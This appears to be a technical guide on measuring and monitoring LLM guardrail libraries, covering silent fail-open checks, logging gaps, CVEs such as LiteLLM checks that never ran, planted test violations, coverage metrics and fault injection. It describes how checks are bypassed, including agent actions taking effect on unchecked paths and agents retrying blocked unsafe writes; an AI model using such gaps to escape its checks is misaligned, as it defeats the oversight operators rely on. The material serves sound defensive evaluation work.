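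Testing the conditions themselves works only for conditions the developer has listed. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that the rules didn't mention, and all five got past the check in every trial. In one, the agent deleted a file that another job had just started to use. Adding a test for such jobs to the deletion command wasn't enough when the deletion and the job overlapped, because the database could run the test on data from before the job appeared. The deletion was safe in all 100 overlapping trials only when both programs had to lock the file's record first.

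After blocking a write, the system should tell the agent why. When Zheng and colleagues told the agent only that the version had changed and showed it a possibly outdated copy of the data, it retried the unsafe write in 48.2 per cent of cases. When they named the failed condition and gave the current value, it did so in 1.6 per cent. The check would block the retries too, but each one takes time and may keep the customer waiting.

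### Rules that rely on wrong data

A rule can also fail because the facts it uses are wrong from the start. Suppose the shop allows three refunds per customer per month, and its monitor gets the count from an order service. If the service doesn't filter by customer name and counts everybody's refunds, the monitor blocks valid requests. If it returns only the first page of results with no sign that there are more, the monitor may allow a fourth refund.

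*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research services with requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed search filter. Eleven returned a wrong or incomplete result for at least one mistake while reporting success, and one count was 691 times too large.

Seven open-weight models then answered questions about how many records in a catalogue met certain conditions, while the catalogue silently returned wrong counts. Without a guard, 74 per cent of the answers were wrong. A model judge reviewed the results, with or without extra data from a consistency check, and its verdict was either given to the agent as advice or used to block the result. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

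| What the judge could use | Verdict as advice | Verdict blocks the result |
|---|---|---|
| The catalogue's answer only | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The answer and the consistency check's data | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking and the extra data each barely helped alone. A wrong count looks just like a right one without the extra data, and the agents usually reported a suspect count anyway when nothing blocked them.

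The consistency check compares the catalogue service's answers to related queries. Suppose the agent asks how many delayed orders the shop has refunded, and the service ignores the refund condition and returns 90, the number of all delayed orders. The check then requests the number of delayed orders without a refund and the number of all delayed orders, and gets 90 both times. The first two counts should add up to the third, but they add up to 180, so at least one of the answers must be wrong.

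SilentGuard, which Dip and colleagues built, runs this check automatically and withholds any count that fails. It needs no judge and reduced wrong answers to 1.7 per cent. In the same test, the share of wrong answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, fell from 89.4 per cent to zero. When the catalogue had no faults, the open-weight models were correct as often with SilentGuard as without it.

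SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. When the catalogue was faulty, the share of correct answers from the open-weight models fell from 16.4 to 2.4 per cent. Giving no answer is usually acceptable for a refund limit, since the application can pass the request to a member of staff. The check also can't detect errors that keep the counts consistent. In a test of six new kinds of fault, it left 24.5 per cent of answers wrong, all in cases where the counts still added up. If the shop can count refunds from its own payment records, those records are a safer basis for the limit than a consistency check on an unreliable service.

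## How enforcement failures are detected and reported

If a guard blocks a harmless question, the customer may complain. If a check can't run, the software usually records an error. But if a check runs and misses a violation, the log looks the same as it would for a harmless reply. A business that relies on complaints will hear about many false blocks and few misses, and it may keep loosening its checks without learning how many more violations get through.

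| What went wrong | What the operator could notice |
|---|---|
| The check blocks acceptable text | Complaints, and a violation in the log |
| The check can't run and fails closed | An error, and complaints |
| The check can't run and fails open | An error, if anyone looks for it |
| The check finds a violation but nothing stops it | A violation in the log, although the customer got the reply |
| The check misses a violation | An ordinary pass |
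| The text never reaches the check | No entry, or one that looks normal, as with files in the AISIX gateway |

Even false blocks can go unnoticed. In NeMo Guardrails, one check for personal data answered violations with a misleading "I don't know" until NVIDIA replaced that message with a refusal in version 0.21.0. A customer who got the old message after a false block would probably have blamed the model rather than the check.

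### Result objects in OpenAI Guardrails

Each check in OpenAI Guardrails returns an object with four fields, which OpenAI's *Types* defined as follows in October 2025:

- `tripwire_triggered` is true if the check found a violation.
- `execution_failed` is true if the check didn't run properly.
- `original_exception` contains the error that stopped it.
- `info` contains further details and must include the text that the check examined.

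Suppose the developer mistypes the name of the model that judges messages. With the default settings, the result would look something like this:

```
tripwire_triggered: False
execution_failed:   True
original_exception: "model not found"
info:               {"checked_text": "Where is my kettle?"}
```

Now suppose the application decides what to do with this code:

```
if result.tripwire_triggered:
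    block()
else:
    send_reply()
```

The first field is false, so the application sends the reply as if the check had passed it. To tell "did not run" from "safe", the code has to read the second field first:

```
if result.execution_failed:
    hold_for_review()
elif result.tripwire_triggered:
    block()
else:
    send_reply()
```

A dashboard that counts only triggered tripwires can show unchecked requests as safe. If the judge is down for a tenth of the shop's 100,000 daily requests, 10,000 requests are misreported this way. The same error can occur with Mend's library, where a check that fails to run returns both `execution_failed=True` and `enforcement_triggered=False`.

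The second field is reliable only if the check sets it correctly. Its default value is false, so if a developer's own check catches a timeout and returns "no violation", the result looks like a real pass. OpenAI's code rejects a result that records a failure without an exception, but it can't detect a failure that the check never recorded.

The examined text in `info` can also help detect truncated input. If the application sent a 3,000-word message and `checked_text` contains only the first 400 words, something cut the message before it reached the check. But storing these objects also stores any personal data the customers typed.

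### Histories in Guardrails AI

Guardrails AI keeps a history of calls on each Guard, including every attempt the model made. In its example of asking the model again, the history has two attempts, so the developer can see that the first answer failed even though the customer would receive only the second. The history is part of an object in the running program, so the application has to save a copy of anything the developer wants to keep.

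The result also has a field called `validation_passed`, whose value depends on the action as well as on the original text. A sentence with a name and an email address produces `False` if the action is `noop` and `True` if the action is `fix`, because with `fix` the library replaces the name and address with placeholders before it sets the field. A developer who counts `False` values to learn how often the model leaks personal data would therefore see the count fall after switching to `fix`, even if the model leaked as much as before.

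A record of a violation may also be incomplete. When Guardrails AI prints the reasons this sentence failed, it lists the name but not the email address. Someone who used such a list to decide which customers to notify about a leak could miss some of the data.

### Logs and traces in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails can produce a trace of each request, which is a record divided into timed steps called spans. According to NVIDIA's *Tracing Guardrails*, traces cover the rails that ran, the calls to language models and any errors. Since version 0.16.0, they have followed the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, so developers can view them in the same tools as traces from their other software.

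Traces can reveal a check that didn't run. If every reply should go through a card-number check and a tone check, a program can search each trace for both names and raise an alarm when one is missing. It should do this only for replies that passed, because a check that blocks a reply may end the sequence before the later checks start.

An overall status is less informative. In Red Hat's example, a message with an email address gets the status "blocked", along with a status for the individual check and a list of the rails that ran. A harmless message gets "success", which means it passed every configured check. If the developer forgot to configure the card-number check, a message with a card number would also get "success".

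Before version 0.24.0, the IORails engine didn't distinguish between a block for a violation and a check that failed to run. NVIDIA lists the change among that release's fixes. Without the distinction, an outage that makes a check block everything can look to operators like a wave of attacks.

By default, traces leave out the text of messages and replies, so the shop can confirm that the card-number check ran and passed a reply, but it can't find out later whether the verdict was right. Developers can turn on `enable_content_capture` to store the text, but NVIDIA warns that the text can include sensitive information and that extensive data collection may slow the system. The shop could store the text of a small random sample of conversations and limit who can read it.

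Before version 0.14.0, turning on tracing in NeMo Guardrails changed the behaviour it was supposed to record. According to NVIDIA, the library replaced the response, which could cause a crash or an exception. A developer who tested an application with tracing off and then turned it on in production would have deployed untested behaviour. NVIDIA doesn't specify what replaced the response, so it isn't clear whether unchecked text could have reached a user.

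Upgrades can also interrupt monitoring. Version 0.15.0 dropped support for the old tracing configuration, and the format introduced in 0.16.0 changed the names and structure of spans. An alert that searches for a name the library no longer uses will find no violations, whether or not any occurred. The shop should therefore also set an alert for missing data.

### Planted violations

The most direct way to find a silent failure is to send a known violation through the live system and check the result. For example, every ten minutes the shop could send a message containing a test card number through the same route its customers use and confirm that the model receives only the placeholder.

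Output checks are harder to test this way because the model has to produce the violation and may refuse. The shop could set the application to substitute a fixed reply containing the test number just before the output checks run. The rest of the test should use the same streaming settings and actions as a real reply.

A single test can reveal that a guardrail is not examining requests, as a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway shows. Eric-c (2026), in *litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)*, a report to the vulnerability database VulDB, describes two checks that never examined ordinary chat requests. One searched for banned keywords and the other called Microsoft's Azure content-safety service. Both examined a request only if its type was "completion", but LiteLLM assigned the type "acompletion" to requests that arrived over the web. The checks therefore exited immediately, and LiteLLM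 forwarded the requests to the model.

Failing closed wouldn't have helped, because the software detected no failure. Eric-c demonstrated the flaw by banning the word "bannedword" and sending a message that contained it. Any administrator who ran the same test after installing the check would have found the problem within a minute.

Health monitoring would probably have missed the failure. The NeMo Guardrails server, for instance, has had health-check endpoints since version 0.24.0, but a response from one shows only that the server is running, not that it can recognise a card number.

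Planted violations are much better at detecting a check that has stopped working altogether than one that fails occasionally. A test every ten minutes makes 144 tests a day. If failures are random, these tests would detect a 1 per cent failure rate on about three days in four, but a 0.1 per cent failure rate on only about one day in seven.

The tests also cover only violations that somebody thought of. A pattern check that catches the planted number every time may still miss the same number written in words, so the shop should vary the wording. It should also test each route separately, such as a streaming chat, a batch job and an email tool.

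### Log-only periods and block rates

Before a new check starts blocking, the shop can run it in log-only mode and have staff label a sample of what it flags. In the earlier example, staff would find that more than 95 per cent of the guard's flags are mistakes before it turned away any customers.

A log-only period also gives the shop a normal rate of flags to compare with later. If a check flags 9 per cent of messages for a month and then flags none for an hour, it has probably stopped working. A sudden rise might come from an attack or from a new product whose name resembles a banned word.

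After the switch to blocking, customers should no longer receive any flagged replies. The shop can test this without anyone judging the text, by comparing the checks' verdicts with the application's record of what it sent. If a flagged reply was still sent, the verdict had no effect.

According to NVIDIA's *Metric Reference*, the IORails engine in NeMo Guardrails separately counts all requests, requests that ended in an unhandled error, and requests that a rail blocked. An operator can divide blocked requests by all requests and set an alert on that rate. But the blocked counter is labelled only "input" or "output". If one of five input checks stops working, the other four may keep the total close to normal, so the operator also needs a count for each check.

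The error counter presumably also misses requests that continue after a check fails open, because they don't end in an unhandled error. According to NVIDIA's *Enable Guardrails Metrics*, OpenTelemetry metrics were available only on IORails as of May 2026, so configurations running on the older LLMRails engine had no such counters.

Block rates are a poor measure of how many violations a guard misses. Of the guard's 9,380 daily blocks, only 425 are violations. If it stopped catching violations but kept flagging the same good requests, blocks would fall by only 4.5 per cent, and an ordinary change in traffic could hide that. Alerts on rare violations are also slow. If the card-number check normally blocks two replies a day, it will block none on about one day in seven by chance, so a single day without blocks is weak evidence that the check has failed.

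Counting how often a check runs can reveal messages that bypass it. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists a metric that counts requests to the operation that applies a guardrail. If the shop should check each of its 100,000 daily messages once but the count is only 80,000, part of the application is probably sending messages to the model unchecked.

### Reading what the guard let through

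None of these methods finds ordinary misses, where the check runs normally but misjudges a text that nobody planted as a test. Somebody has to read text that the guard passed to find these misses, and random sampling is inefficient because violations in that text are so rare.

The shop's guard passes 90,620 requests a day, of which 75 are violations. A random sample of 1,000 contains 0.83 violations on average, and there is a 44 per cent chance that it contains none. The shop could easily read the whole sample, which takes almost 17 hours at one minute per request, and wrongly conclude that its guard misses nothing. Reviewers would have to read about 3,600 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, and one is far too few to estimate a rate.

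Reviewers can find more by reading more of the requests that the guard was unsure about. Suppose the guard blocks at a score of 0.5, and most of the violations it misses score just below that. Reviewers read 500 requests from each of two groups:

| Guard's score | Passed requests | Violations among them | Average number in a sample of 500 | Requests that each sampled one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
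| 0.3 to 0.5 | 4,620 | 60 | 6.5 | 9.24 |
| Below 0.3 | 86,000 | 15 | 0.09 | 172 |

The reviewers now find six or seven violations on average instead of fewer than one, for the same amount of reading. These examples are useful for improving the guard. But violations make up about 0.66 per cent of the sample, eight times their true share, because the reviewers chose the requests most likely to contain them.

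To correct for this, the shop multiplies the violations found in each group by the number of requests each sampled request represents. That number is the group's size divided by 500. If the reviewers find seven violations in the higher-scoring group and none in the other, the estimate is 7 × 9.24, or about 65 missed violations a day, which is close to the true figure of 75.

The estimate is much less certain than it seems. A single violation in the sample of 500 low-scoring requests would add 172 to it. Finding none doesn't rule out a large number, since if the full group of 86,000 contained about 500 violations, a sample of that size would still include none of them one time in twenty. Attackers try to write messages that the guard scores as harmless, so the most serious misses may be in this group, which reviewers sample least. The shop should keep reading some low-scoring requests even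 if reviewers rarely find violations in them.

If the guard gives no scores to sort by, the shop can run a different judge on the text the guard passed, send reviewers mostly the cases where the judge disagrees with the guard, and apply the same kind of correction.

Rules that a program can test exactly don't need sampling. The shop can search its payment records every night for refunds above 100 euros without an earlier identity check, and each one it finds is a definite failure to enforce the refund rule. The money has already gone, but the shop learns of the fault within a day.

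### Release notes and advisories

Developers who use a library also depend on other people to report failures they haven't found themselves. They can learn of these failures from release notes or from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) system, which assigns identifying numbers to publicly known security flaws. Dependency scanners such as GitLab's compare a project's packages with a list of known flaws and warn the developer about matches, but they won't normally warn about a defect that appears only in release notes.

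Many advisories for guardrail software concern attacks on the computer that runs it rather than missed violations. Two early ones for Guardrails AI involved XML, a text format the library used for configuration files. JFrog's *JFSA-2024-001035519* (2024) describes CVE-2024-6961, which affected versions before 0.5.0. If a developer loaded a configuration written by an attacker, the library could insert a private file from the developer's machine into the prompt, and the model could then repeat its contents. CVE-2024-45858 was more serious because a malicious file could run any code on the machine. It affected versions from 0.2.9 until the fix in 0.5.10, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024).

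Similar problems continued in 2026, in two cases where installing a guardrail gave attackers another way in. On 11 May, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, 0.10.1, on PyPI. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) reports that security researchers identified it within about two hours and that PyPI quarantined it. LiteLLM lets users write guardrails as Python code, which is supposed to run inside a sandbox. X41 D-Sec's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* reports that a logged-in user could break out of that sandbox.

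### Vulnerability or ordinary bug

A check that silently stops enforcing has sometimes been treated as a vulnerability and sometimes as an ordinary bug. The LiteLLM flaw that Eric-c reported was assigned CVE-2026-12797. NVIDIA listed the two defects that made NeMo Guardrails fail open by mistake under "Documentation and Behavior Fixes" in the notes for version 0.24.0. It didn't label either as a security problem there, so a developer who installs only security updates might have skipped the release.

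The difference may depend more on who found the defect than on how much harm it could do. Eric-c submitted the LiteLLM flaw to a vulnerability database, whereas a company that fixes its own code may just describe the change in its release notes.

A CVE number doesn't guarantee an accurate or prompt warning either. The public record, VulDB's *BerriAI litellm Completions banned_keywords.py async_pre_call_hook authorization* (2026), attributes the flaw to "manipulation of the argument prompt", which suggests that the checks fail only when someone attacks the gateway. But according to Eric-c, every ordinary chat request skipped them. The record also names only the keyword check, so a developer who used the Azure check might conclude that the flaw didn't affect them. Eric-c submitted the report on 23 April 2026 and the record appeared on 21 June, so anyone who relied on the record had no warning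 for about two months.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797* explains more clearly that administrators believe their checks are active when none runs. Red Hat calls this a problem of confidence in the controls, "not a path to code execution or data exfiltration", and gives it a preliminary score of 4.3 out of 10. This assessment seems right for a company that uses the keyword check to block swearing. But if a company uses it to stop employees from sending the names of secret projects to an outside model provider, the flaw exposes confidential data.

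Severity scores for the same flaw can differ a lot:

| Flaw | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's checks never ran | 4.3, from Red Hat | 6.3, from VulDB |
| Users could bypass the guardrail in n8n | 3.7, under version 3 of the scoring system | 6.3, under version 4 |
| LiteLLM's custom guardrails could run harmful code | 2.1, from LiteLLM's own advisory | 7.2, from Red Hat |

The n8n flaw is closer to an ordinary miss. n8n, a workflow automation tool, has a building block that checks text against a rule. OSV's *GHSA-fvfv-ppw4-7h2w* (2026) reports that a user could write a message that bypassed the block's default instructions, and that version 2.10.0 fixed this. It suggests that administrators who can't upgrade limit access to trusted users and assess how a bypass would affect their workflows.

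It makes sense to reserve CVE numbers for faults that a software update can fix, because too many messages can fool a judge to list them all. A check that exits before reading anything is such a fault. Developers who rely on the check for security have as much reason to want a warning as they would for a broken password check, but they may miss the warning if the flaw gets a low score. Both scores given to the LiteLLM flaw were below 7, so a team that reviews only flaws scored 7 or higher would have ignored it.

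## Measuring coverage and reliability

Developers need to measure coverage and reliability separately, because a single score can't distinguish a library that enforces every rule badly from one that enforces a few rules very well and the rest not at all. Coverage is the share of required constraints, content paths and conditions that have a check. Reliability is how often an existing check runs, returns the correct result and has its intended effect.

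### A test table

The shop can record both in a table with a row for each constraint and a column for each path or condition. In this invented example, each percentage is the share of test violations that the library stopped:

| Constraint | English chat | Turkish chat | Very long message | Streamed reply | Email tool | Peak load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No card numbers sent out | 99% | 99% | 99% | 70% | No check | 99% |
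| No legal advice | 85% | 60% | 70% | 65% | No check | Untested |
| No jailbreak messages | 85% | 55% | 50% | – | – | 40% |
| No refund above 100 euros without an identity check | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | – | 100% |

Dashes mark combinations that don't apply. Of the other 20 cells, 18 have a check, so coverage is 90 per cent. Reliability in the tested cells, however, ranges from 40 to 100 per cent. The untested cell counts towards coverage although nobody knows how well the check works there. The rows should come from the shop's own policy, because if the developer took them from the library's list of checks, every row would have a check.

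Each condition needs its own column because a guard's error rates can change a lot from one condition to another. *LongGuard* (2026) hid harmful passages in ordinary chats, source code and Chinese text. As total length rose from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the average share of harmful inputs that six guards caught fell by 33 to 41 per cent, depending on the surrounding text.

Some systems avoid this problem by refusing long messages. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that a guardrail that Uber uses in production rejects requests over the context limit before the check runs. The table should record both false blocks and violations stopped for those requests.

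Testing every combination of language, length, path and load would take too long, but some are worth reporting separately. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much in other languages, while the guards that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion. The effect was largest for long instructions in languages with little training data, so the paper suggests testing those first.

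### Measuring coverage alone

Developers can measure which actions reach a control without measuring whether the control judges them correctly. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect, such as calling a tool over the web, writing a file directly or leaving a program running in the background. It also identifies which paths a control could check from each of eight placements, ranging from no control to one inside the kernel, the operating system's innermost layer.

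To test these predictions, they replayed the same 15 actions on each setup, without a language model, and compared the control's own log with a kernel sensor's record. They classified each action as checked, bypassed, or prevented by something outside the policy, such as a network block.

Before each run, the control had to block an action that its policy prohibited, so that a control that hadn't finished starting up wouldn't produce false bypasses. A denial counted only if the kernel sensor found no trace of the action, so the test didn't rely on the control's own report.

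One setup combined a gateway with the agent software's own permission checks. It checked every tool call, but eight other actions, including direct network connections and file writes, took effect unchecked. Adding more controls of these two types wouldn't have helped, because neither type sits on the paths those actions take. A control in the kernel could in principle check 13 of the 15 paths, but the one tested, ActPlane, checked only 7 of the 15 actions and missed all the tool calls.

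Toyoda and colleagues classified NeMo Guardrails as a control that runs inside the agent's own process, based only on its documentation. According to their analysis, such a control checks five of the 15 paths, plus a sixth in some setups. Their experiments covered only four paths, so most of the analysis is still untested.

The share of paths covered also depends on what the agent can do. If the shop's assistant has no command line and can't write files, several of the unchecked paths disappear, so coverage improves without any new check.

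### Multiplying the four probabilities

The four conditions for enforcement (reach, running, judgement and effect) give a formula for the share of violations that a library stops:

P(stopped) = P(covered) × P(runs) × P(flagged) × P(action takes effect)

Each probability after the first applies only to the violations left from the previous step. Suppose checks cover 95 per cent of violations, run 99.9 per cent of the time, flag 85 per cent of the violations they examine, and always block what they flag. The result is 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.85 × 1, or about 81 per cent. Out of 1,000 violations:

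| Step | Probability | Violations lost | Violations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by a check | 0.95 | 50 | 950 |
| Check runs | 0.999 | 1 | 949 |
| Check flags it | 0.85 | 142 | 807 |
| Action takes effect | 1 | 0 | 807 |

Perfect judgement would stop 142 more violations, complete coverage about 42 more, and perfect availability only one more. If the developer sets the action to log only, the last probability becomes 0, and so does the product. The log would still record 807 violations, so a dashboard that counts flags would look the same.

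The formula assumes that checks fail open. If they fail closed, they also stop the violations they couldn't examine, which is about one more violation in this example.

Multiplying figures from different tests can give the wrong share of violations stopped. Suppose the 85 per cent was measured on short English messages, but half of the covered violations are in long documents, where the guard catches only 50 per cent. The guard then catches 67.5 per cent of the violations it examines, and the library stops about 64 per cent of all violations instead of 81. The developer can avoid this error by sending violations through the whole application and counting how many take effect, and can still use the separate probabilities to find what to fix.

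The same calculation applies to good requests. If the guard flags 9 per cent of the good requests it examines, the library blocks 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.09, or about 8.5 per cent, of all good requests. Extending the guard to more paths would therefore block more good requests as well as more violations.

### Two invented libraries

Suppose the shop has 25 constraints and can choose between two libraries:

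| | Library A | Library B |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints covered | 20 | 10 |
| Reliability on each | 80% | 98% |
| Average over all 25 | 64% | 39% |
| Constraints enforced at least 95% of the time | 0 | 10 |

If library A enforces 20 constraints, each 80 per cent of the time, and library B enforces 10, each 98 per cent of the time, then an average of 16 constraints hold with A and 9.8 with B. But if a shop needs each constraint to hold at least 95 per cent of the time, all ten of B's constraints meet that requirement and none of A's do.

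The average treats all constraints as equally important, so the shop may prefer to weight them by expected harm, which is how often violations occur multiplied by how much harm each one does. Suppose A covers B's ten constraints and ten others, and these twenty account for 95 per cent of the expected harm. A then prevents 0.8 × 95, or 76 per cent, of the harm. B prevents more if its ten account for more than about 78 per cent.

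In a weighted average, many small harms can outweigh one very serious one. If tone violations are common enough, a library that controls tone well could score higher than one that stops large fraudulent refunds. To guard against this, the shop can set a minimum reliability for each constraint where a single violation does lasting damage, and use the weighted average only to choose between libraries that meet those minimums.

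It may be able to use both A and B. If it used B for ten constraints and A for the other ten, the average would be 71 per cent, and ten constraints would meet the 95 per cent requirement.

Real products can vary much more between rules than these two do. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guards on requests that broke 27 rules derived from the European Union's AI Act and reports an F1 score for each rule. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, averaged about 0.43, but its scores for individual rules ranged from 0.07 to 0.70. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails averaged about 0.26 and ranged from 0 to 0.65.

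Even the better scores may be misleading. LLM Guard scored 0.667 on four of the rules, the same score a guard would get by flagging every request in a test set split evenly between violations and acceptable requests. If the test set was split that way, LLM Guard may not have distinguished between the two at all on those rules.

### Running the same inputs with checks on and off

To find out what the library adds to the model's own refusals, the developer should run the same inputs twice, with the same model and settings, and turn the checks off for one of the runs.

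*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested NeMo Guardrails on a system that reads security logs. The model alone caught 50 of 200 malicious inputs. With NeMo Guardrails in front of it, the system caught 189, and false blocks rose only from 0 to 0.1 per cent. But the median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The system ran on one Apple computer, and a request that passed needed three model calls in a row, each much longer than the single call in the unguarded version. The delay would probably be much shorter on server hardware.

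Developers should measure the delay separately for requests the library allows and those it blocks. A block can end a request early and make the library seem faster than it is for ordinary customers. In the household-robot benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that one guard reduced the average time for safe tasks by 9 per cent. It also wrongly blocked 18 per cent of those tasks, which probably explains much of the reduction.

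### Choosing the test cases

A test set needs good requests as well as violations, or a guard that blocks everything would get a perfect score. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) compares two NeMo Guardrails configurations on a roughly balanced set of prompt attacks and harmless prompts:

| | Pattern check | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 51.1% | 88.9% |
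| Attacks blocked | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| Good prompts blocked | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Median time per check | 14 ms | 45 ms |
| Execution errors | 1 | 1 |

The classifier made fewer errors of both kinds and added about 30 milliseconds. Listing execution errors separately matters because counting them as passes or blocks would confuse checks that failed to run with checks that ran but performed poorly.

Some of the acceptable requests used for testing should resemble violations. For the shop, a customer might ask what refunds the law requires, or quote a scam email and ask whether it is real. If a check is tested only on greetings and delivery questions, the results don't show whether it can recognise acceptable requests like these.

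Error rates on such a set don't predict error rates on ordinary traffic, which contains far fewer borderline cases. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) gives this caveat for its own pattern-based guard, which caught 69 per cent of violations and was right in 73 per cent of the cases it flagged. It also recommends reporting the two figures separately. The shop can keep a second set, drawn at random from its traffic, to estimate how many customers the guard would block.

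The developer should also hold back some test cases while choosing thresholds and writing prompts. Otherwise the guard may do well only on the examples used to tune it. In *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own guard, the threshold came from held-out data and kept the combined false-block rate at or below 1 per cent across 16 public datasets.

The evaluation split the examples row by row, so two versions of the same attack could end up in different groups. Keeping all versions of an attack in the same group would give a better estimate of how the guard handles new attacks. The 1 per cent limit applied to the datasets combined, so the rate on any one of them could have been higher.

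### Injecting faults

Ordinary tests seldom reveal what happens when a check can't run, because the guard is usually working. The developer can place a small program between the application and the guard and have it imitate failures:

| Injected fault | What the program does | Expected result for a refund | Expected result for a check on tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Delays the verdict past the time limit | Refund waits for a member of staff | Reply goes out, with a record that the check didn't run |
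| Guard unavailable | Returns a server error | Same | Same |
| Malformed verdict | Returns empty or truncated text | Same | Same |
| Wrong verdict | Returns "safe" for a violation | A fixed cap in the payment system stops it | Violation gets through |

Each fault needs two tests, one with a violation and one with an acceptable request. If only the acceptable request is tested, a library that fails open gives the same result as one that is working normally. A wrong verdict produces no error, so testing this fault with a violation shows whether any other safeguard would stop the violation.

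Comparing two libraries this way is fair only if both are tested with the same faults. *ContinuityBench* (2026), which tests how gateways switch between model providers, scheduled faults in advance for 150 conversations, so each system encountered the same timeout, server error or rate limit at the same point in the same conversation.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) made each tool step fail with a set probability, from 0 to 50 per cent, and tested plausible but wrong outputs separately. Because this probability applies to each step, longer tasks encounter more faults, so the developer should also report results by task length.

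Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, combined tool failures with unsafe tool calls. They replayed recorded tasks under five levels of policy, with 45 runs at each level:

| Policy | Unsafe actions blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.6% |
| Schema checks | 0% | 35.6% |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden tools added | 0% | 35.6% |
| Limits on arguments and budgets added | 59.7% | 13.3% |
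| Approvals and redaction added | 68.1% | 6.7% |

A count of checks would not have shown how many unsafe actions were blocked or how many tasks were completed. The second and third levels had more checks than the first but didn't block any more unsafe actions. The strictest policy blocked about two thirds of the unsafe actions, but the number of completed tasks fell from 16 to 3.

All three experiments introduced faults into model providers or tools, not the guard. Their methods are useful, but their results don't establish how any guardrail library behaves when its own checks fail.

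### Repeating the tests after an update

Because model judges can change their verdicts on identical input, the developer should run each case several times and record how often the library stops it. The developer should also repeat the whole test after any change to the main model, the judge, a prompt or the library, and on a regular schedule, because providers can update hosted models without announcing it. Testing need not take long. Red Hat's test of the trained classifier took just under three minutes on a laptop.

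Evaluators should compare results case by case, because the total can stay the same while different violations get through. Suppose the library stops 270 of 300 violations both before and after an update, but the update fixes 15 earlier misses and lets through 15 violations that the library used to stop. If the new failures all involve card numbers, the update has made the shop less safe. Running the old version twice shows how many verdicts change by chance.

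A comparison also requires that nothing else has changed. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they have the same dataset version, labels, measure, threshold policy and test program. A developer who improves the test set while upgrading the library should also run the old version of the library on the new set.

### No failures in 300 tests

A library that stops all 300 test violations may still have a true miss rate of about 1 per cent. If it misses a share p of violations, it passes 300 independent tests with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent at p = 0.01 and lower at higher miss rates. When no test fails, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent would therefore take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

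This applies to each cell of the test table separately. Testing each of the shop's 18 covered cells 300 times would take 5,400 tests, but some cells need fewer. Showing that a check stops at least 95 per cent of violations takes only 59 tests without a failure.

Judging Library B's reliability would also take more evidence than a score of 98 per cent. If that score came from one miss in 50 tests, B's true reliability could be as low as about 91 per cent, which is below the shop's requirement. If it came from 4 misses in 200 tests, B's true reliability could be as low as about 95.5 per cent.

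These limits assume that the tests are independent and resemble the violations that occur in use. If the 300 tests consist of 30 versions of each of ten attacks, they may provide little more information than ten tests.

Attackers can try different wordings, learn from each block, and reuse whatever works, so their messages aren't random. At a miss rate of 1 per cent, 100 independent random attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and a skilled attacker should do better than that. Once somebody finds a message that works every time, the average miss rate no longer reflects the risk.

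The shop can therefore have people attack the system, record how many attempts they need to succeed, and report that number separately from the miss rate. Such tests are still rare for some kinds of guard. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published test in which attackers adapted to a policy-based monitor. That test used a single attack template against Progent, which withstood it.

### NVIDIA's evaluation tool

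NeMo Guardrails includes a tool for testing a configuration. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluate Configuration*, the developer supplies a list of policies, a set of interactions with their expected outputs, and a prompt for a judge model. The tool runs the interactions, and the judge model checks each response against each policy.

The main result is the compliance rate, the percentage of applicable interactions that comply with a policy. The overall rate is a weighted average across policies. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Methodology* describes the compliance rate as similar to accuracy because it counts both blocked violations and good requests that the system answered. Developers who want precision or the share of violations caught have to calculate them with other tools.

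An average compliance rate can hide a complete failure. In NVIDIA's example, the policy against engaging with toxic content applies to every interaction, including ordinary questions about holidays and pay. If 20 of 215 interactions are toxic and the assistant engages with all 20, it still complies in the other 195, so its compliance rate for that policy is about 91 per cent. Averaging this rate with those for easier policies would produce an even higher figure.

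Older results from NVIDIA's documentation, in a copy hosted by Mintlify, cover 10,165 messages, of which 7.2 per cent were harmful. Llama Guard classified 94.4 per cent of the messages correctly but caught only 44 per cent of the harmful ones.

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* presents results from the tool for a chatbot that answers questions about a company:

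| Configuration | Score | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 75.01% | 0.91 s |
| Content moderation added | 83.0% | 1.29 s |
| Jailbreak detection added | 89.1% | 1.36 s |
| Topic control added | 98.9% | 1.44 s |

NVIDIA labels the score "policy violations detected", but it must be a compliance rate, because the first configuration has no guardrails to detect anything. Without guardrails, the model violated the policies 25 per cent of the time, and adding them reduced that to 1.1 per cent.

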